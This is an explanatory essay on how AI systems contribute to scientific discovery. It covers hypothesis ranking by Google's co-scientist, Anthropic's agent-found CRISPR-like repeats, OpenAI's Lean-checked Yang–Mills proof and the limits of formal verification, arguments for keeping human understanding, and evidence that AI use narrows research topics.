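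They also built a simulation to illustrate what heavy use of AI might do to a field. In it, many studies estimate the size of each effect, and researchers believe the average of the estimates they can see. AI allows more studies, but it also makes their errors more alike and leaves more null results unseen. Shared errors make each extra study much less informative, as they do with a language model's repeated answers. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 studies give about as much information as 20 independent ones, so researchers would learn more from 100 independent studies.

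Hidden null results add a bias that more studies can't remove. In the simulation, estimates below zero count as null, and other scientists see 25 per cent of them when people do the research and 15 per cent under full automation. If scientists see all the other estimates, the average estimate they see for an effect that doesn't exist is 0.48 standard deviations of a single study's error when people do the research and 0.59 under full automation. Full automation therefore increases the bias, but most of it is already present when people do the research.

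In Bao and colleagues' simulation, a field learns most at an intermediate level of AI use, and the best level is lower for mature fields than for young ones. They present this as an illustration and didn't fit the numbers to data. The result depends on their assumption that AI makes errors more alike and leaves more null results unreported. It would change if, for example, agents published every failed experiment. Agents might do this more readily than people because it takes them no extra effort.

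### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write proposals or review them. The reviewers were not told which proposals came from a language model, and they rated the model's proposals as more novel than the researchers'.

Si and colleagues then tested whether the AI ideas kept their advantage when researchers carried them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas from either people or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their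 lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

This seems to be the best evidence that a good rating for a proposal can mislead. A proposer can easily claim that a new method will outperform the old one, and a reviewer has no results to check the claim against. However, the study covered only 43 projects in one field, with ideas from a 2024 model. The size of the drop could be quite different today, particularly for systems that can run quick experiments before proposing anything. The same caution about ratings still applies to the survey by Bao and colleagues, because the scientists in it rated hypotheses that nobody had tested.

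### How Google's co-scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist tries to improve hypotheses before anyone tests them. It consists of several agents that run on Google's Gemini models, under a supervising agent that assigns the work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Towards an AI co-scientist*:

1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, with any restrictions.
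2. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
3. A reflection agent reviews each draft as a referee would, and checks whether it is new and whether its assumptions hold.
4. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.
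6. A meta-review agent looks for faults that keep coming up in the reviews and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

The agents can also consult specialist databases and AlphaFold, according to Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players know well. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

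1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis with a lead of 200 points should win about 76 per cent of the time. Apart from the scale, the formula for this probability is again Bradley–Terry. After each comparison, the winner gains as many points as the loser drops, and the change is bigger if the result was a surprise. The model that Bao and colleagues trained predicts the choices of scientists, while the co-scientist's ratings predict the choices of Gemini.

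Google's team found that on difficult exam questions, answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct. This is encouraging, but new hypotheses are harder to judge than exam answers, because exam questions have settled answers and a model may have learned much of what it needs to recognise them.

Laboratory results are better evidence. In one study, researchers tested some of the compounds the co-scientist had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, on four lines of cancer cells and one of healthy cells. Thakur reports that one compound, KIRA6, was most active against one cancer line and less active against two others. In another study, two of three drugs the co-scientist had recommended for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

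Both results show that the system can propose compounds with some biological effect, but we can't infer much from them about how often it is right. With two successes out of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish are also later found to be useless or harmful in patients. Zitnik contrasts this with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free, so a system can try a huge number of bad ideas to find a good one. A biomedical test costs far more and provides only partial evidence.

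### The gene-transfer test at Imperial College

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested the co-scientist on a question they had already answered. They study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria. These elements make their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. A given phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the team had found the same elements in very different species. After years of work, they found that the elements take tails from many different phages, which lets them enter different species.

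In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked the AI co-scientist how the genetic elements had spread so widely, before publishing their own answer. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one matched theirs. The paper presents the match as a sign of what such systems can do.

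The dispute is about how much relevant information the co-scientist already had. In March 2025, New Scientist pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails to spread, and that the system had received this paper. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

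That is less impressive than finding the mechanism from nothing, but it still looks like a real achievement. The researchers had the same information and had written some of it themselves. By New Scientist's account, they had assumed that an element could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell, and the system may have succeeded because it wasn't limited by that assumption. This resembles Melvin's random search, which wasn't guided by the physicists' preference for symmetry. It is also close to Swanson's method of linking published findings.

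Still, this was one question, and the people who asked it knew the answer. People who have solved a problem tend to describe it in a way that makes the solution easier to see, for instance by leaving out facts that had misled them. In a fairer test, several laboratories would write down their questions before they had answers, and the co-scientist and outside biologists would receive the same questions and papers. The co-scientist's ranking of the hypothesis first would mean more if few of the biologists also ranked it first.

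### Anthropic's DNA repeats

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a finding that nobody at the company knew in advance. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search by AI agents "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In their one brief, the scientists asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

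*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The finding came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme spotted a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting it.

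Anthropic calls the system ART. It occurs in phages and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The repeats look like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART lacks CRISPR's cas genes. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but Anthropic thought the partner gene and the repeats were new.

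Anyone with the phage's DNA sequence can check that the repeats exist. Anthropic's scientists also found that the phage copies them into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of that phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The hypothesis that made the announcement exciting, that ART might cut or rewrite DNA in a useful way, is still untested.

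Many biologists objected that noticing a pattern is the easy part. *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (O'Donnell, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes the later steps of working out what an enzyme does and then making it do something useful. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it is a real change that agents took a broad direction and judged for themselves what mattered in the data, but that most of the work lies between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge. Anthropic points out that CRISPR was first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. That shows why such patterns are worth reporting, but not how many of them lead to useful knowledge. The results of following up the other 18 reports would help show how good the agents' judgement is.

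### Who made the discovery?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group made the discovery before Claude did. The researchers involved say they had studied the same structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Mestre had kept drafts of his thesis and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Recul quotes him as calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more earlier knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

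Both groups had access to the DNA sequences, so they could easily have found the same pattern independently. If they did, Mestre's work would support the claim that the agents have good judgement, because an expert had thought the same structures worth years of study. If the model had somehow learned of his results, the search would be much weaker evidence of what agents can find for themselves. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the finding alone. The Imperial College case was easier to judge because everyone could read the 2023 paper.

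It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the people who ran the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Those experts chose the database and decided to look for reverse transcriptases, which had already led to interesting biology. A less experienced team might have had the agents search somewhere less promising.

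Some critics go further and say that a machine can't make a discovery at all, because it doesn't understand what it has found. The philosophers Duede and Friedman disagree. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, they argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in what is known, not on abilities such as awareness of one's own thinking or a general understanding of the field. This seems right for ordinary cases. Swanson didn't have to understand arteries as well as a physician to find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, and few people would deny him credit for it.

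On this view, the agents could count as having discovered the repeats, provided that the gap was still open to them and nobody had supplied the answer. Nobody has yet discovered what ART does. Credit for the repeats could also be shared, since the scientists chose where to look and the agents chose what was worth reporting. The agents also did some agenda-setting, in the sense used above, because a passing observation became the subject of a laboratory's experiments, although people at Anthropic made the decision to pursue it.

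## Theories and proofs that people can check but do not yet understand

ART's repeats are easy to confirm but still unexplained. In mathematics, the gap between checking a result and understanding it can be even wider, because a computer can check every step of a proof that no person has followed. The proof must be written in a formal language that a program such as Lean can read. Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so a model's hidden biases can't make Lean accept an invalid step.

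### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

In 1954 the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it through well-tested approximations and computer simulations. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains that there was supposed to be an exact theory behind these, but nobody had proved that it made sense. When mathematicians ask whether quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, they are asking whether this exact theory makes sense.

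The difficulty lies in an average. To predict a quantity O, physicists average its value over every possible configuration A of the field:

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA

S(A) is a number called the action, and configurations with a large action contribute little to the average. Z is the total of all the weights. There are infinitely many configurations, and in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) nobody had shown that the average has a definite value. Physicists therefore replace space and time with a finite grid of points, on which the average is an ordinary integral. To prove that the theory exists, mathematicians must show that the averages converge as the grid becomes finer and that the resulting theory satisfies suitable axioms.

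OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had done this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks. The result is the first of two steps in a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The second step, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, is still open.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand them. For Yang–Mills, it approached David Gross, a Nobel laureate who made an important discovery about these theories, and he put together a committee of five. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, is a major figure in making such theories mathematically sound.

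The committee kept the proof private while it worked, which annoyed many mathematicians and physicists. The prose version alone ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The committee began with the Lean version. Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were checking whether the Lean version's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

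On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Every step of the proof could therefore be valid while the theorem still fell short of the announcement, and it took specialists to notice. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

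The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that its construction relies on. The committee's statement doesn't name that work, but *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on the two-dimensional theory, notes that OpenAI built partly on Balaban's work. In the late 1980s, Balaban made progress on keeping the four-dimensional theory under control as the grid becomes finer. Lean can't detect a missing citation. Credit matters for understanding as well as fairness, because a reader who knows which steps come from Balaban can start with papers that a person wrote and other people have studied.

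### What a proof checker leaves open

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those lines as a well-formed statement, but it would reject any proof of them.

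A false statement is therefore a fairly safe mistake. The greater danger is a true statement that is weaker than its author intended, because it can have a valid proof. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, describes one for Yang–Mills whose definitions are not tied to Yang–Mills theory, and a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its existence claim. Gross's committee examined a different statement, which had the same kind of fault in a much milder form.

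Sometimes the formal proof that comes with a paper doesn't prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

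Comparing a formal statement with the intended one can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to read the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post argues that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes sense, because if a bad definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But the proof is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra, because "Every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true if the list also contained something that didn't belong there.

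Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the writer's computer ran out of memory while checking it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

A successful check also doesn't explain why a theorem holds. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher who had read another of OpenAI's proofs complained that the interesting ideas were buried in its fourth section, with no sign that they were important. He wrote that there was a Lean proof, "but that doesn't give me any understanding", and he expected understanding to take time.

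Quanta Magazine describes a similar case, in which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove that a certain mathematical object exists. The mathematician Abouzaid said that a formal version was making people confident of the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun". People may have missed the object partly because an influential 1996 paper, now thought to be wrong, claimed that it couldn't exist and gave a whole field a bad prior. If the model had learned from the same literature, that claim evidently didn't constrain it.

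Finally, a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem matters. 4 gravitons explains that the existence of Yang–Mills theory was not an urgent question for most physicists, because their approximations already worked. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 wanted formal proof to add to existing practice without replacing it. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they also ask that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. The experience of Gross's committee suggests why expert guidance is sensible.

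### Why no program can certify a theory about the world

A program can check that a prediction follows from a theory's assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of the world, so the agents in Arai's laboratory had to test their derivation by experiment. Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for less than three dollars each, and found mistakes in several of the physicists' own solutions.

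Those problems had definite answers, and someone had already chosen which problems to solve. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation to do and which details of the problem to throw away. In 1983 Robert Laughlin had to explain the strange behaviour of a vast number of interacting electrons, which no computer could calculate directly. He guessed a formula with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. Physicists could test it, and it earned him a Nobel prize.

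Testing doesn't always decide between rival theories, however. Bayes' rule for two theories, A and B, is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where D is again the data. The odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how much better A predicted the data than B did.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories, and the data can justify part of that preference. Suppose an instrument can show ten readings. Theory A predicts one of them, while theory B has an adjustable number that lets it fit any of them and makes all ten equally likely. If the instrument shows the reading A predicted, the data favour A by ten to one, because that reading had a probability of 1 under A and 0.1 under B. A scientist who began with even odds should now give A a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

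Suppose theory C makes all the same predictions as A but adds a substance that no instrument can detect. The data favour neither, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. Physicists faced something like this after 1905, when Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether made the same predictions for moving clocks and rulers. Most came to prefer Einstein's, which needed no ether. This was reasonable, but no measurement of clocks or rulers could have settled the choice.

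When a model both proposes theories and ranks them by plausibility, its prior can determine the choice between them, and the data can't correct that choice. Quantum gravity may be the field most exposed to this problem, since testing its theories would need machines far beyond present technology. Huxiu's article on AI in physics, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), points out that a model can produce self-consistent theories of quantum gravity that nobody can test. Physicists can produce them too, but more slowly. If a model produced a thousand, checking their algebra would remove only the inconsistent ones.

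### The argument for human understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni think that people should keep understanding science even if machines become better at it. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a machine-checkable proof or a vaccine against a new virus. People would use the answers, and they should, but nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

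Their argument doesn't rely on present flaws in AI. They assume that it is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than scientists at the core tasks of science, though not that it shares human values. The main premises are:

1. One indispensable aim of science is understanding. A person can know a fact because a reliable source reported it, but has to grasp for herself how and why it is so in order to understand it.
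2. A community holds this understanding together. No physicist understands all of physics, but the members between them must be able to explain and challenge its claims.
3. Understanding has to last, so each generation must pass on its skills as well as its results.
4. People pursue science for human ends, which determine what is worth understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni call the combined aim "durable collective human understanding". An archive of correct answers that nobody can explain would not meet that aim. They conclude that scientists should delegate a task to AI only if the community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. They add that people should keep authority over research goals.

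The argument depends mostly on the first premise. In support of it, they say that understanding is valuable in itself, that people need it to notice when something has gone wrong, including with the AI, and that a society can't really govern itself if it can't question what it relies on. They also cite *After science* (2025), in which Evans and Duede observe that AI may give people control over nature faster than it gives them understanding.

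The point about noticing errors would probably persuade the most readers, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the AI is better than people, because a less accurate scientist who overrules a more accurate machine will usually make things worse. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a good record doesn't guarantee accuracy in new fields or show that a system pursues human ends, and that someone has to check this independently. They accept that the point would be somewhat weaker if people could verify that an AI's aims matched their own. The argument would then rest more on the value of understanding and self-government, and someone who wants only cures from science could reject it.

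### Verified but not yet understood

Heidari and Mohseni propose a label for results that arrive faster than people can absorb them. A finding is verified if someone has checked it by a method the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood only if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Under their proposal, a paper reporting an AI's result would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and a later paper that relies on an unexplained result would say so. Funders would pay people to work out explanations, starting with results that many other results depend on or whose failure would do the most damage.

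The label is easier to check than a scientist's account of how she used AI. Nobody can see whether she formed her interpretation before consulting a model, but a referee can ask her to explain the result and may discover if she has falsely claimed to understand it.

The Yang–Mills case shows that a yes-or-no label would be too crude, though. The committee understood the formal theorem well enough to see that it was too weak, and Balaban's papers explain part of the approach. There may be other parts of the proof, which is more than a thousand pages long, that nobody understands. A label that listed the steps people can explain would be more useful.

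The word "verified" also covers very different amounts of evidence. A formal proof leaves almost no doubt about the theorem it states, but Heidari and Mohseni also count the authors' own check that an experiment reproduces, which leaves much more doubt. A remedy that has passed one trial may still be unlikely to work, as in the dietary example above. A medical paper that labels a result "verified" would therefore also need to include how it was verified.

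Mathematicians faced a version of the problem in the 1970s, when Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof used a computer to check more cases than a person could. Heidari and Mohseni say mathematicians eventually accepted it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and understood the program. An AI's proof may come without such a strategy, and someone then has to extract one. Heidari and Mohseni also cite the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026), whose sixteen authors base their norms for using AI in mathematics on the value of understanding.

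### Lives, experts and machine colleagues

Heidari and Mohseni argue that insisting on understanding need not cause deaths by delaying a cure, because doctors can use a treatment that has succeeded in clinical trials before anyone can explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. They could likewise give patients an AI-found drug labelled "verified but not yet understood" while researchers looked for its mechanism.

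This deals better with delays after a treatment is found than with delays in finding it. Handing the experiments and interpretation wholly to AI would normally fail their test, even if it were faster. They would allow an exception if the stakes were exceptional, the decision was public, and the people affected, or their representatives, approved it democratically. The results would then get priority for later explanation. Many diseases kill steadily without ever becoming an emergency, and it isn't clear that they would qualify.

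Explaining known results also uses money that could pay for new ones, as Heidari and Mohseni admit. If a funder moves a fifth of its budget from finding treatments to explaining them, the search must become 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as productive to find as many treatments as before. Understanding could plausibly make a search 25 per cent more productive in some fields, for example by showing which other diseases share a mechanism. In others it might contribute nothing, because the AI was already searching well without it. Heidari and Mohseni would accept some loss for the sake of understanding, but they don't say how much.

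Another objection is that scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni reply that an expert's knowledge remains within the community, where others can question her and hold her to account. If no person understands an AI's output, nobody can fill that role. They cite the philosopher Ortmann, who argues that established reliability is enough to justify relying on AI. That seems right for using a result. A patient taking lithium needs good evidence that it works, but doesn't need anyone to understand how. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether science should give people more than reliable results.

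Science has lost understanding before. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their software's calculations by hand. In these cases, Heidari and Mohseni say, the understanding usually passed to specialists such as toolmakers, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. In the case of Yang–Mills theory, however, more people may end up understanding the subject than before AI took it on. According to 4 gravitons, few people worked on the existence of the theory, which seemed too hard to build a career on. Gross's committee now plans to recruit experts and hold meetings about the proof.

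A more radical objection is that AI systems could become members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would count towards collective understanding. Heidari and Mohseni reply that it still wouldn't be human understanding, which is what lets a society judge claims about the world it acts on. Here they largely repeat their premise that science serves human ends, so the reply won't persuade anyone who rejects that premise. Their point about accountability depends less on it. Scientists stake their reputations on their claims and can face sanctions, while present AI systems can do neither, though Heidari and Mohseni concede that this could change.

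Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft of their own paper herself, but she discloses that the wording of the central definition and the two-part test began as suggestions from Claude. Claude also identified four of the main objections. By their standard this use of Claude is acceptable, since both authors answer for the argument and can defend it. But the objection that science has always lost understanding came out of a seminar with colleagues, so a model can help scientists a great deal with an argument and still miss an objection that people will raise.

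### Aims of science that machines could share

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Mario Krenn, who wrote Melvin, and the philosopher Heather Champion also imagine an oracle and find it insufficient, because scientists would want to know how it reached its predictions. But they want to define the aims of science, including understanding, curiosity and novelty, without reference to people. The definitions would apply equally to people and machines, so that developers could build artificial scientists to pursue those aims.

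Krenn and Champion start from a definition of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations. For example, an engineer has this kind of understanding if she can tell that a bridge will sag in the middle before working out by how much. The definition does not require a human being, but Krenn and Champion admit that it is hard to apply to an algorithm, because everything an algorithm does is a calculation.

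Krenn's group has already put the idea into practice. They designed Theseus, a successor to Melvin, to produce results that people could understand more easily. It represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes every part that isn't needed. The physicists could usually see at once why its solutions worked. In one design for entangling particles with two possible values, they recognised a structure that they could extend to particles with more values.

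Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had been developing for decades. The AI found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. The physicists could confirm this by calculation, but after six months of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked. The designs are verified but not yet understood in Heidari and Mohseni's sense, and they are a good example of what Evans and Duede have in mind.

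Other aims are easier to turn into numbers but lose something on the way. Krenn and Champion discuss Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result moves a prior:

surprise = Σ posterior(h) × log₂[posterior(h) / prior(h)]

The sum runs over the rival hypotheses h. If a physicist was 99 per cent sure that Yang–Mills theory existed and a proof made her certain, the surprise is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. If she had been only 50 per cent sure, it would be one bit. This captures why the proof changed little for many physicists. But a clearly explained proof and one that nobody can follow would get the same score if both produced certainty, so an artificial scientist that maximised surprise would have no reason to explain its proofs. Krenn and Champion don't claim that the measure covers everything scientists mean by surprise, let alone understanding.

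Krenn and Champion suggest a "Teacher AI" for results like the detectors, which would explain new ideas, set exercises and keep track of what its students have learned. If it worked, people could come to understand results that they would never have found, which would largely satisfy Heidari and Mohseni. It might do less to preserve research skills, since a student can follow a lesson without being able to do the research. Krenn and Champion know of no serious effort to build one.

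Both pairs of authors would also leave the broad direction of science to people, so they disagree less than their starting points suggest. They do disagree about a theory that a machine understands and no person ever could. A definition of understanding that includes machines would count that part of the world as understood by science, whereas Heidari and Mohseni would count it only as verified. Krenn and Champion also see a drawback for people, and ask, without answering, what would still motivate scientists to understand the universe once each had gone from explorer to "passive student".

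## What happens to the range of research when many scientists use the same models

A scientist can understand and check everything a model suggests to her and still contribute to a problem that appears only across a whole field. Suppose that 50 laboratories choose from the same 100 hypotheses, and each can afford to test two. Two of the hypotheses have a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the other 98 have a 10 per cent chance. A laboratory that picks at random can expect about 0.21 true findings. One that uses a model to identify the best two can expect 0.6, nearly three times as many. The field as a whole does worse as more laboratories use the model:

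| Laboratories using the model | Different hypotheses tested | Different true findings expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6.6 |
| Half | 41 | 4.5 |
| All | 2 | 0.6 |

The model's advice is correct, and the loss comes entirely from everybody getting the same advice. A second independent test of an idea adds a lot to the first, but a fiftieth adds almost nothing. Competition would limit the damage, because a laboratory that knew 49 others were testing the same idea would probably choose a different one, but laboratories often don't know this until the papers come out.

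### Papers that use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI. Measured against human experts' labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that BERT flagged, and its maximum is 1. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

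Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times the citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. These differences give scientists a reason to adopt AI whether or not it improves their research. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools, up from 37 per cent in 2024. Only 22 per cent of American respondents, however, thought AI would make their work better.

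To measure how much ground the papers covered, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into an embedding. They then drew random batches of 1,000 papers and calculated what they call knowledge extent:

extent = max |pᵢ − c|

Here pᵢ is the embedding of paper i and c is the average embedding of the batch, so the extent is the distance from c to the farthest paper. It was typically 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for the rest. Hao and colleagues describe this as a smaller volume of topics, but they measured a distance and didn't count topics. A single outlying paper could change this measure. However, the AI papers also had lower entropy, which means they were bunched more closely around certain problems.

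Papers that build on AI research also had less to do with each other. If n papers cite the same earlier paper, and k citations link them to one another, their engagement is

k / [n(n − 1)/2]

Ten papers have 45 possible links between them, so nine citations among them would be 20 per cent of the possible links. Engagement was 22 per cent lower around AI papers. Hao and colleagues think scientists are gathering around popular problems without building on each other's answers, and sometimes duplicating work they haven't noticed.

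These results are weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science than the paper's title suggests. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not a field with what it would have been without AI. Papers that use electron microscopes presumably also cover less ground than all other papers, because microscopes suit only some questions, but that wouldn't mean microscopes had narrowed science. Whether they had would depend on what the scientists would have done without them. Some of the difference could even come from vocabulary, since mentioning neural networks may by itself make abstracts' embeddings more similar.

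The advantages for individuals are also hard to interpret, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may take up AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. This rules out some alternative explanations, but career records don't capture every difference between scientists, and Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their most useful clue is that AI papers were concentrated on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

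Most of the study period also came before language models. The most common methods in the AI papers were programs that find patterns in data, such as support vector machines. The results from 2023 onwards look similar, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. A scientist who got her hypothesis from a chatbot and didn't mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user. The study is therefore mainly about AI as an instrument, and much less about AI as a source of priors and hypotheses. The analysis of 39 million abstracts described above does cover the ChatGPT years, but it can't identify who used a model.

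Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for traces of language models in the wording of preprints. Scientists who used the models posted more papers, as in Hao and colleagues' study, but they also cited a more varied literature. The two studies don't contradict each other, because people can read more widely and still work on the same few problems.

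### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold allows a cleaner test, because its predictions arrived suddenly and added much more information about some proteins than others. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) tracked research on 546,646 well-documented proteins. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8 per cent of the proteins in the database Hill and Stein used, so AlphaFold added little information about those. For the others, the predicted structure was mostly new information.

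Biologists had written far more about the solved proteins, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth:

relative effect = (growth factor, unsolved) / (growth factor, solved) − 1

If the number of papers per thousand proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 for solved proteins and from 100 to 132 for unsolved ones, the effect would be 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20 per cent. Hill and Stein's estimates for basic research range from 15 to 40 per cent. The new papers on unsolved proteins were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests the predictions were a cause.

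The average solved protein still gains more papers than the average unsolved one, so a field can shift towards neglected proteins and remain very unequal. Some of the extra research on unsolved proteins may also have moved over from solved ones rather than adding to the total.

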